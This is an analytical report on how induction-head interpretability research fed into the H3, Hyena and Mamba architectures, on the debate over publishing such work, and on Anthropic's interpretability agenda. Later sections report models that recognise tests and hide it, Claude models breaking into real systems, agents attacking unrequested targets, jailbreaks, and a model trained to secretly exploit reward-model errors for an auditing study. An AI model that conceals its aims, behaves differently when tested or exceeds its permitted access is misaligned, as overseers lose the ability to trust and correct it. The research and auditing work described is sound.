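The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. They examined 34 models at many points during training. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew suddenly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed during the same period. In ordinary one-layer models, induction heads never formed and in-context learning barely improved.

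The two changes could have had a common cause. Perhaps models learn at that point to combine heads across layers, and induction heads are only one of several results. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix information from its own token and the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number, and σ(α) always lies between 0 and 1. The change provides the tag without a separate head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than before.

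Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. This is strong evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in those models, but the team had no such experiments for its largest ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the team found heads that copied random sequences and also matched words in a sentence to their French and German translations. That makes a broader role plausible, but the researchers described the evidence for large models as correlational.

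Later work supports part of the hypothesis. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of three language models with every induction head disabled. When predicting artificial sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) still treat induction heads as particularly important and derive how the time they take to form grows with the length of the text.

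Olsson and colleagues gave safety reasons for the work. If abilities can appear suddenly during training, dangerous ones might too, and in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long prompt. But in-context learning also makes language models much more useful, because it lets one model do many tasks without retraining, so anyone trying to replace attention needed to know how attention made in-context learning possible.

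### H3: designing a layer to pass the test

Engineers wanted a replacement because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

In this formula $u_i$ is the input at step i, $x_i$ is the summary and $y_i$ is the output. A, B, C and D are learned during training, and in the early versions they stayed the same at every step. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse at predicting language than Transformers, the standard attention-based architecture.

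In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why. They tested models on two small artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears partway through a sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the sequence consists of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and the model must give the number paired with a given letter. Attention solved both tasks perfectly. On the induction task, where guessing would score 5%, two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%.

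From these failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens far apart in a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The layer computes Q, K and V from its input, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In the earlier example, the shift part delays K by one step, so "Ada" is still available when "Quill" arrives. Multiplying by V then passes "Quill" into the diagonal part, which keeps it for the rest of the text. When "Ada" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves "Quill". The shift works much like the first head of an induction circuit, and the final multiplication much like the second.

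H3 solved the induction task perfectly. In language models of about 125 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state space designs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, beating the Transformer.

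Here the tasks came first and shaped the layer, so other researchers can trace the design choice to the finding. The induction task helped improve quality, and lower quality had kept people from using the faster architecture. The reported speed gains had other sources. A hybrid H3 model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer because it carries a fixed-size summary, which state space models already did. A separate algorithm called FlashConv made training faster by using the hardware better.

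### Hyena and Mamba

A few months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They replaced its state space parts with long filters generated by a small network, and allowed more rounds of multiplication. They cited the induction heads paper to support the idea that attention uses only a small portion of its capacity for comparing tokens, which suggested that a method that needs less computation could match it.

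That citation explains why Poli and colleagues thought the project was worth trying, but the recall task also helped decide what they built. They tested several ways of making the filters on increasingly hard versions of associative recall, and filters generated by a small network did best. They also found that architectures ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on ordinary text. If that holds more widely, a designer can reject bad ideas in small experiments before paying for a large training run. This could matter more than any one layer, because it would speed up the search for architectures in general.

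Hyena matched a Transformer of about 355 million parameters with 20% less training compute. At around 125 million parameters, the two used almost the same amount. The Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as an efficient version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but was no faster on texts of a few thousand tokens.

Mamba came out in December 2023 and became better known than either of the others. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used induction as one of two examples to show what was wrong with earlier state space models. The other was selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens and ignore irrelevant ones scattered between them. A model that updates its summary in the same way at every step can't choose what to keep. Gu and Dao therefore made parts of the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case the new rule is

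$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the summary and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token $x_t$. When $g_t$ is close to 0, the model ignores the token. When it is close to 1, the token replaces what was there before.

With this change, accuracy on selective copying rose from 18.3% to 97.0% in an otherwise plain design. The H3 architecture scored 57.0% with its original state space layer and 99.7% with the new one. Mamba also solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens after training on sequences of 256. Gu and Dao reported that it generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size, and that a 3-billion-parameter version performed as well as Transformers twice as large. But those larger Transformers came from an older family called Pythia. At sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba roughly matched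 Transformers trained with a more modern recipe.

Mamba's connection to Anthropic is weaker than H3's. Induction helped Gu and Dao explain the problem and later provided an impressive test, but the selective copying results support their solution more directly. The selective copying task came from earlier work on memory in neural networks, and the solution generalises the gates that recurrent networks had used for years. Mamba inherited part of its overall structure from H3, so some of Anthropic's influence was indirect.

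Tri Dao worked on all three designs, and Daniel Fu and Christopher Ré worked on both H3 and Hyena, so the designs shouldn't count as independent cases of spillover. One closely connected group found the idea useful and kept using it. This is good evidence that the influence was real, but weak evidence that architecture researchers in general depended on Anthropic.

### Would it have happened anyway?

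Associative recall was an obvious substitute for the induction task. Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published well before Anthropic existed. It also exposed the same weakness, though less dramatically. The older state space designs scored 86% and 78%, while attention scored 100%. Poli and colleagues describe H3 as a response to failures on associative recall, and they used the same task to choose Hyena's filters.

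But Olsson and colleagues provided a reason to take such a simple task seriously. Most puzzles that one architecture can solve and another can't probably have little to do with language. Evidence that real language models rely on this kind of recall made it sensible to design a layer around it. The existing task would probably have led somebody to a similar layer eventually, so the finding likely saved time rather than making H3 possible. The amount of time is a guess, but several groups were already working on state space models, so months seem more likely than years.

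There is also a useful comparison in Fu and colleagues' own results. They tested an older design, Gated State Spaces, both alone and with two attention layers added:

| Design | Score on the induction task (%) | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

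Without attention, H3's perplexity was three points lower than the older design's. With two attention layers, the gap was only 0.2 points, presumably because those layers could do the recall that the older design couldn't. The models were small, and perplexity may not reveal differences in particular skills. Still, the comparison suggests that a layer built to pass the induction test adds much less when a model keeps some attention.

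The descendants of these designs have mostly spread as hybrids. AI21's Jamba mixed Mamba layers with attention in 2024. In 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H mixed attention with layers from Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used a related kind of recurrent layer with attention. This line of research has therefore reached serious open models, mainly because it lets them process long texts with fewer computing resources. Mamba's selection rule may help these hybrids more than H3's design would have, but the work on induction heads influenced that rule less than it influenced H3. The leading closed developers publish few details of their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether their best models use anything similar.

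### The argument over publishing

H3 alarmed some people in AI safety soon after it appeared. Their concern was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* in 2023. They reported that two recent capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and that the researchers behind those papers had confirmed this. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpreting specific networks had otherwise led to very few capability gains, perhaps only because the tools were still weak.

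They generally favoured publishing, because public results let more people work on alignment, expose mistakes and help newcomers find jobs. But they expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications would be little evidence that the sixth was safe. They suggested that researchers first share privately any findings that could greatly advance capabilities, and publish the rest widely. They thought probes were less risky than fundamental insights, and that further examples of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk.

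The induction heads paper would have been a hard case under this scheme. It described a circuit, but that circuit appeared in every model with at least two layers and seemed to explain a general ability, which made it useful to designers. A reviewer in early 2022 might have noticed that, but would have found it much harder to foresee that the useful part would be the task the researchers used to define the heads, rather than the circuit itself.

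Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their opinions. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction heads paper at Anthropic, was concerned about direct effects like this one. But he thought that trying to predict indirect effects, such as somebody building on a basic insight years later, was too difficult and would paralyse the field. He cared more about which projects researchers chose, because a project that would do harm if published was usually not worth starting. Stephen Casper argued that most methods for making networks easier to interpret made them perform worse, which was a reason to publish those methods. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its findings only internally and promised not to use them for capabilities.

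In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, James Payor said he admired Anthropic's work on Transformer circuits, but "I still expect it was pretty harmful to publish." He gave Hyena as an example of an architecture the work had inspired, and thought capabilities researchers would benefit more because there were more of them and their task was easier. Another commenter replied that the same work had drawn many people into interpretability, which would be a huge benefit if they produced good research. That benefit is plausible but much harder to measure than a new architecture.

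Another commenter guessed that publication norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%. If dangerous capabilities were 36 months away and progress became 10% faster, they would arrive in about 33 months, so c would be a little over 3. But that guess covered norms for a whole field, and no one offered evidence for it. A different commenter agreed that norms could have a substantial effect but thought secrecy would also slow interpretability and, on balance, make the world less safe.

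The argument resumed in September 2023 under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which was about H3. Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance attributed to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He thought most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the models get larger. Hybrid models have since spread, which weakens his argument about state space models in general, but not necessarily about what the induction finding contributed.

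A more critical commenter pointed out that interpretability had led to very few new alignment methods either, and blamed Anthropic's broad exploration. The commenter argued that researchers who study Transformers in general will mostly discover things that help with capabilities, because those are easier to find, while studying how models represent values is more likely to help with safety. H3 fits that pattern, but it's only one case, and Olsson and colleagues did have safety questions in mind. In another reply, a commenter disputed that the easier field gains more, arguing that one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, while the first workable way to solve an alignment problem could add a lot.

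Charbel-Raphaël (2023) also raised the capabilities objection, as part of a broader attack on the field in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that interpretability good enough to help with safety would probably help with capabilities too. He also doubted that it would be much use for detecting deception, and said that researchers mainly used it to explain results afterwards, with little success at predicting anything. In the introduction, he admitted that he had deliberately overstated some claims to start a discussion. H3 counts against his claim about prediction, since Fu and colleagues used a finding about existing models to work out what a new one would need, though they applied it to capabilities rather than safety.

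Richard Ngo replied under Charbel-Raphaël's post that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs create possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He was defending the possible benefits, but the same uncertainty applies to spillovers. Anyone reading about induction heads in March 2022 would have found it hard to predict Hyena.

In 2023, Olah described Anthropic's case-by-case review of releases, which allows the company to hold back a finding like this one. His description doesn't cover how the company weighed the induction heads paper, or whether it would make the same decision after seeing H3.

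### How large a speed-up the case supports

For the induction heads paper, the c of the gap test (the months by which research brings dangerous capabilities forward) is hard to put at exactly zero, even counting publication alone, since the finding shaped at least one architecture and that architecture influenced others. But a large value would need much more evidence. Hyena's 20% saving in training compute gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 12 months. A 20% saving is then worth

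$$12 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 3.9 \text{ months}$$

if it holds for the largest models and every leading developer uses it. If only a quarter of the saving is due to the finding, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it carries over to frontier models, the expected value of c falls to about 0.1 months, or three days. The halving time, the quarter and the one-in-ten chance are all invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of faster text generation. Even so, it would take quite different assumptions to get from this case to a c of several months.

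A small c is weak evidence about the next finding. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few results have most of the impact, an average over ordinary papers could look harmless until a harmful one appears. c also leaves out the rest of the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits years of work on attention, including studies of unusually large internal values and of "attention sinks" (tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information), with many fundamental improvements to models. Those gains belong in Anthropic's account only if its research contributed to them, but they make it harder to argue that understanding models rarely helps people build better ones.

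The case also can't show how much, if at all, Anthropic's own engineers used the finding privately. Their colleagues had already found induction heads in small models before the 2022 paper.

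## Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay

Two years after "Core Views", Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* for readers who might be new to the field. Anthropic had earlier described interpretability as a big, risky bet. Amodei now wanted governments, universities and rival companies to help finish the work before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Engineers had been borrowing from interpretability research for more than two years, but he doesn't mention examples such as H3 or Mamba, and he never discusses whether the research speeds up AI capabilities. The closest he comes is a remark near the end that his proposals, which include speeding up interpretability, have "few meaningful downsides".

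### Steering without stopping

After a decade in AI, Amodei believes that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but that people can still choose what to build first, which applications to pursue and how to release them. He writes: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, though he doesn't use the term. Since he expects very powerful AI either way, he wants interpretability to mature first.

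Amodei thinks many of AI's risks stem from the opacity of models. Hidden deception is the most obvious, but he also blames opacity for misuse. Developers try to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into answering anyway. Developers can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error. Amodei suggests that if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that models with public weights carry further dangers, because anyone can remove the protections.

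Amodei also argues that interpretability could help with science and with the welfare of AI systems. AI can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists can't interpret, and interpretability had begun to help them understand these patterns. Researchers may also someday need to judge whether a model is suffering. They couldn't rely on its own reports, because training might have taught it to report that it is fine even if it isn't.

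Opacity probably contributes to all of these problems, but removing it might not solve them. Programmers can read every line of an ordinary operating system, and attackers still find new ways in. Attackers might likewise keep finding new jailbreaks for a model that people could read. The argument is much stronger for deception, because there the developer needs to know what the model is computing while it behaves well.

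### The evidence for an "MRI for AI"

Amodei also uses the term "MRI for AI" for the brain scan he hopes for. As evidence that it is achievable, he first cites the features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, some of them quite subtle, such as "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found 30 million features in this medium-sized model, which is at most about 3% of its concepts if even a small model contains a billion.

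That percentage is a poor measure of how much of the model they understood. Researchers decide how many candidate features an autoencoder can have, so the count partly reflects the autoencoder's size. A map of common concepts might also explain most of a model's ordinary behavior. But a safety team is more interested in rare concepts, which are probably overrepresented in the missing 97% because an autoencoder is trained on fewer examples of them.

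The circuits were more recent and seem to have impressed him more. Besides the Dallas example, Anthropic had traced how a model plans ahead for rhymes in a poem and shares concepts between languages. Anthropic had so far traced only a few circuits by hand and was trying to automate the process. The only evidence on whether interpretability could find a model's faults was the exercise with a deliberately flawed model.

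Amodei concludes that interpretability is "on the verge" of a major breakthrough. He would "bet strongly" that on its current path it will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He notes that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. This progress is real, but it is weak evidence of how long the rest will take. Tracing a few circuits shows that the method works in some cases, but a reliable diagnosis requires it to work in almost all cases, including on larger models that don't exist yet. Amodei gives no calculation for the 5 to 10 years, so the figure is best treated as an expert's guess.

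He also argues that partial progress in the race is useful, because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. In 2019, Ben Pace had argued roughly the opposite, that making a system slightly more transparent doesn't make it slightly more secure. They could both be right about different faults. A partial map of a model's features could expose a clumsy habit of cheating that involves many common features, but it would be much less useful for finding a rare, well-hidden plan.

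### Two dates several years apart

Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He found it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Put next to his forecast for interpretability, these dates give a rough size for G, the number of months by which safety tools arrive after dangerous capabilities:

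| | Very powerful AI | Reliable scan | G (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable dates | December 2027 | April 2030 | 28 |
| Least favourable dates | January 2026 | April 2035 | 111 |

The real gap could be smaller, because "as soon as" gives an early date rather than an expected one. But even on the most favourable dates in the table, interpretability is more than two years late. Amodei's case for urgency rests on this gap, since at its current pace the field will probably be too late.

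Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". This is much sooner than the forecast of 5 to 10 years, but the goal may also be less ambitious, since a tool that detects most problems could still miss the most dangerous one.

It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met this goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can measure how many planted flaws a tool detects, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. One partial solution comes from wildlife surveys, where biologists estimate a population from the overlap between two separate counts. If interpretability finds a problems in a model, behavioural tests find b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

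$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

If interpretability finds 12 problems, behavioural tests find 20, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Interpretability has then detected 40% of them, which isn't most. The estimate assumes that a problem missed by one method is no more likely to escape the other. A model good at hiding its aims would break that assumption, and the true total would be higher than 30.

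### Research, disclosure and a lead to spend

The first of Amodei's three proposals was for more people to work on interpretability. Anthropic was "doubling down" on it and investing in interpretability startups, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into their own teams. He also appealed to academics, since much of the work is basic science that doesn't need huge amounts of computing power, and especially to neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. Some academics were apparently resisting the field, and he had heard that a major machine-learning conference rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for reasons that looked like a pretext.

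More researchers would increase both the gain for safety tools and the speed-up in dangerous capabilities. Academics normally publish what they find, and the case-by-case review that Olah described in 2023 covers only Anthropic's own releases. A wider field would therefore produce more findings like induction heads with nobody reviewing them first. Amodei doesn't suggest any such review for the people he is recruiting.

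His second proposal is for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. He thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because nobody could yet say what such a law should require. California and New York later passed disclosure laws along these general lines with Anthropic's support, and in June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for binding rules as well.

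The third proposal concerns export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Amodei had long supported them because he wanted democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. In the essay he added that a clear lead would give democracies time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If the United States were two years ahead, for example, it could wait one year and still be a year ahead. He thought well-enforced controls could produce a lead of one or two years, and that this lead might determine whether a working scan was ready when it was needed.

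On Amodei's own dates, the lead from export controls wouldn't be enough by itself. Using all of a two-year lead would reduce the smallest gap in the table from 28 months to 4, and he proposed using only part of it. Faster research would have to close the rest of the gap. Export controls also don't stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei concedes in a footnote that he is "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down to address risk even within democratic countries, because AI is so valuable. He compares trying to make them slow down to stopping a freight train with a toe.

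### A test that developers shouldn't train on

In the eighth footnote, Amodei proposes a rule that affects both safety and capabilities. He argues that interpretability should be the test set for alignment, while methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are the training set. Machine-learning engineers usually keep test data out of training, because a good score on data the model has trained on doesn't show that it can handle anything new. If interpretability is also kept out of training, a scan can reveal whether training has made a model safe or only made it look safe.

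Developers should therefore be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on what the scan shows, such as a feature for deception, because the model could learn to deceive without activating that feature. They should also avoid using the scan too often to guide changes in a single training run, since each use passes on a little information about the test. A developer who tries 16 versions of a training process and keeps the one with the cleanest scan passes on at most four bits, far less than training directly on the scan would.

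As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 100 training runs produce a model with a hidden flaw, and that the scan catches 18 of them with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 18 models, 82 remain and 2 of them, or about 2.4%, are flawed. Now suppose that the developer instead trains the 18 flagged models until they pass the scan, but 9 of them are still flawed. All 100 models now pass and 11 are flawed, so a model that passes is more than four times as likely to be flawed as it was when the developer discarded the flagged models.

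The rule is in some tension with Amodei's medical comparison, in which a doctor scans, treats and scans again. He accepts a limited amount of this repetition, and a developer would gain little from a diagnosis that nobody could act on. But it is unclear after how many scans the test stops being trustworthy.

Following the rule would also limit one kind of spillover into capabilities, because it would discourage a company from using its main models' internal signals of truth to choose which answers to train them on. Amodei's reason for the rule is to protect the test rather than to hold back capabilities, so it covers only part of the danger. A company could follow it strictly and still use interpretability to design a more efficient architecture or decide what its next model should learn.

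### A commercial advantage as a dare

Amodei urges other companies to do more interpretability work and says that Anthropic hopes to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability. He tells competitors who don't want this to happen that "you too should invest more in interpretability!"

The offer is meant to use competition to produce safety research. If Anthropic wins customers because it can explain its models, other companies have to learn to explain theirs, and they may be more willing to do this for money than for safety. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders later talked repeatedly with Goodfire, an interpretability startup that Anthropic had backed, in the summer of 2026. They were apparently responding to security breaches caused by OpenAI's own AI rather than to anything Anthropic was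 selling.

With this dare, Amodei also commits Anthropic to the commercial route by which interpretability can speed up AI. The size of the effect depends on where the customers come from. If a bank switches from OpenAI to Claude because Claude's decisions can be explained, Anthropic gains revenue that OpenAI loses, and the total money available for training larger models stays about the same. But Amodei also expects interpretability to allow uses that are now ruled out because models are opaque, such as mortgage decisions, and revenue from those would be new to the whole industry. If competitors accept the dare, they will all have better tools for finding faults in their models, which is good for safety but also helps them build stronger models.

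### Reconstructing a defence of the spillover

A defender of Anthropic can still build a good argument from the essay. The argument would be that AI is advancing quickly whatever interpretability researchers do, so their work adds little to its speed. The work would still help safety a lot, because developers have few other ways to catch a model that hides its aims. The defender could also argue that catching a dangerous model misbehaving in a scan might persuade people to slow down. Amodei makes some of these claims himself, but the defender has to supply the ones that connect them to spillover.

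| Claim | Where it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop AI progress, and very powerful AI may arrive in 2026 or 2027 | The essay | A lasting slowdown, whether because of laws, agreements or technical limits |
| Interpretability research therefore speeds up AI very little (c is small) | Added | A large gain in a leading model that came from interpretability and that competitors can't soon match |
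| Behavioural tests can't reliably expose deception | The essay | Behavioural tests that find hidden flaws as often as interpretability does |
| Interpretability research therefore brings forward tools that nothing else can replace (s is large) | Added | Tools that remain unreliable, or that improve no faster with more researchers |
| Interpretability is the likeliest source of evidence that could make a slowdown possible | The essay | A slowdown prompted by some other evidence |
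| The chance of a slowdown, together with s, outweighs c | Added | Clear internal evidence of danger that changes nobody's plans |

The possible slowdown needs a new term in the gap test. Let d be its length in months and r the amount by which the research raises its probability. The expected gap is then

$$G - s + c - r\,d$$

Suppose that c is 3, s is 2 and d is 12. Without any chance of a slowdown, the research makes the gap a month longer. If the research raises the probability of a slowdown by 10 percentage points, the gap shrinks by an expected 0.2 months. If it raises the probability by only 5 points, the gap grows by an expected 0.4 months. These numbers are made up, but they show that a fairly small chance of a long delay can reverse the result.

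People working on other defences, such as protection against engineered pathogens, lose c months to the speed-up, but a slowdown would give them d months back too. In the example with a 10-point increase, they lose 3 months and gain an expected 1.2, so on average they are worse off. They would break even only if the research raised the probability of a slowdown by 25 points.

### Does fast progress make c small?

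The first inference in this defence is invalid as it stands, because AI progress that nobody can stop may still be sped up. Amodei's own proposals assume that timing can change, since he thinks a lead of a year or two could decide whether interpretability is ready. If gaining 12 months justifies an export policy, the report should also count a spillover from interpretability research that speeds up AI by several months.

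There is a better version of the inference. Suppose that interpretability makes all further AI research faster by a fraction x, and that dangerous capabilities would otherwise arrive in T months. They now arrive in T/(1 + x) months, so

$$c = T - \frac{T}{1+x} = \frac{T\,x}{1+x}$$

If x is 10%, c is about 5.5 months when T is 60 and only 1.8 when T is 20. Short timelines limit how much a given speed-up can matter, but they also reduce s, because interpretability researchers have only 20 months to find anything useful and the work of new recruits may come too late. Since both s and c shrink, short timelines alone don't determine which is larger.

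The defender could argue instead that others would soon make the same capabilities advances. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". Many well-funded teams are looking for ways to improve models, so any one improvement probably saves the field little time, while a discovery in the much smaller field of interpretability may save years. This is a reason to expect s to be larger than c.

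However, the shortage of interpretability researchers also means that when they discover something that helps engineers design better models, hardly anyone else would have discovered it. The discovery of induction heads probably saved designers only months, because they already had a similar test in associative recall, but the next useful finding may have no such substitute. The argument that others would have made the same advances anyway is therefore strong for ordinary engineering and weakest for insights that only interpretability can provide.

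Anthropic's position as a leading AI company also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He was discussing Anthropic's position in general, not interpretability. But if interpretability helps keep Anthropic ahead, as he hoped in 2025 that it would, some of that acceleration belongs in c.

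The best evidence would come from a developer that used interpretability findings to plan some training decisions, made comparable decisions without them, and checked which models turned out better. Outsiders can only check, more crudely, whether companies that do little interpretability research keep up with Anthropic for years. If they do, Anthropic's private use of the tools can't be giving it a very large advantage.

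### Is detection scarce enough to make s large?

The claim that behavioural tests are unreliable has held up well. Amodei reported in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it believe it was not being evaluated, its behaviour got worse. This is almost exactly what he had worried about in the essay. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't say so. They found these cases by turning its internal activity into written descriptions, then checked the results with other methods.

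But developers can still catch a lot of bad behaviour by reading transcripts of what models write and do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic discovered all four by searching transcripts. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

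That result doesn't establish how scarce the ability to detect problems is, because a transcript search finds only problems that leave a trace in the text. Anthropic expects such traces to become less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, a method that can read that reasoning becomes more valuable.

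Even then, the scarcity of detection doesn't establish that s is large. It would make a working detector valuable, but it doesn't follow that interpretability will produce one, or that more research now will bring one much closer. To establish a large s, researchers would need to show that their tools find flaws that other methods miss, and that the tools keep working as models become more capable. The 2025 exercise gave some initial evidence of the first, but it couldn't establish the second because it tested only one planted flaw in one model.

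### Would a "smoking gun" slow anyone down?

In his freight-train footnote, Amodei says a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if "truly compelling evidence" of the dangers of autonomous AI emerged, and that interpretability is the most likely source of that evidence. This is the most valuable part of the reconstructed defence, because it means interpretability could delay dangerous capabilities as well as speed them up. Such evidence would also give companies a reason to use their lead to slow down, which the export-control proposal does not.

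For r to be large, the researchers must find something, other people must believe them, and those people must accept a costly delay. If each of these steps has a 50% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Any slowdown that would have happened without the discovery reduces r further.

Persuading people may be the hardest part. A critic who dismisses theoretical arguments about deception may not be persuaded by a list of active features, which needs much more explanation than a recording of an AI breaking into a company's computers. The "deception" feature might be active because the model is reading a story about a liar. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by suppressing the feature and showing that the model then stops deceiving people, but the audience would still have to trust an unfamiliar method.

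Events in 2026 also counted against the claim that interpretability was the most likely source. That September, Amodei himself called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason came from looking inside a model. Internal evidence could still matter if it showed whether such an attack came from a mistake, which a company could patch, or from a persistent aim, which it might have to stop and retrain to fix. But interpretability would then be helping people understand a danger they already took seriously, and r would be smaller than the footnote suggests.

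An honest scan could also make people less worried. Amodei accepts that a fair search for evidence of danger must be able to turn up evidence of safety. In the invented example of the 100 training runs, a developer who scans a model starts with a 20% suspicion that it has a hidden flaw. There is an 18% chance that the scan will raise this to certainty, and an 82% chance that it will lower it to about 2.4%. The average is still 20%:

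$$0.18 \times 1 + 0.82 \times 0.024 \approx 0.20$$

So a developer can't expect a good scan to make it more worried about a model on average. The scan is useful because it helps the developer delay only the models that need it. Most of the time, it would give the company a reason to release the model sooner and to offer it for work that customers had previously considered too dangerous. If the scan is accurate, that may be reasonable for that model, but the sales still bring in revenue for training the next one, which may be more dangerous and harder to scan.

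## Interpretability in the making of Claude, 2025–2026

In March 2025, Anthropic tested its interpretability tools on a model in which its own researchers had planted a flaw. By late 2026, it was routinely using such tools to assess new versions of Claude before release, and it had used them to investigate models that broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most of these uses only detect problems, but a few change how a model turns out, and those are the most likely source of a private gain in capabilities.

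### The auditing exercise of March 2025

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports the exercise that Amodei described a month later, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. The flaw was a hidden objective concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF. A reward model imperfectly approximates human judgement, so a language model can learn to get high scores in ways that people don't want.

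The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors without revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

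Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The autoencoders let auditors see which features were active during a suspicious answer and then find other text that activated the same features.

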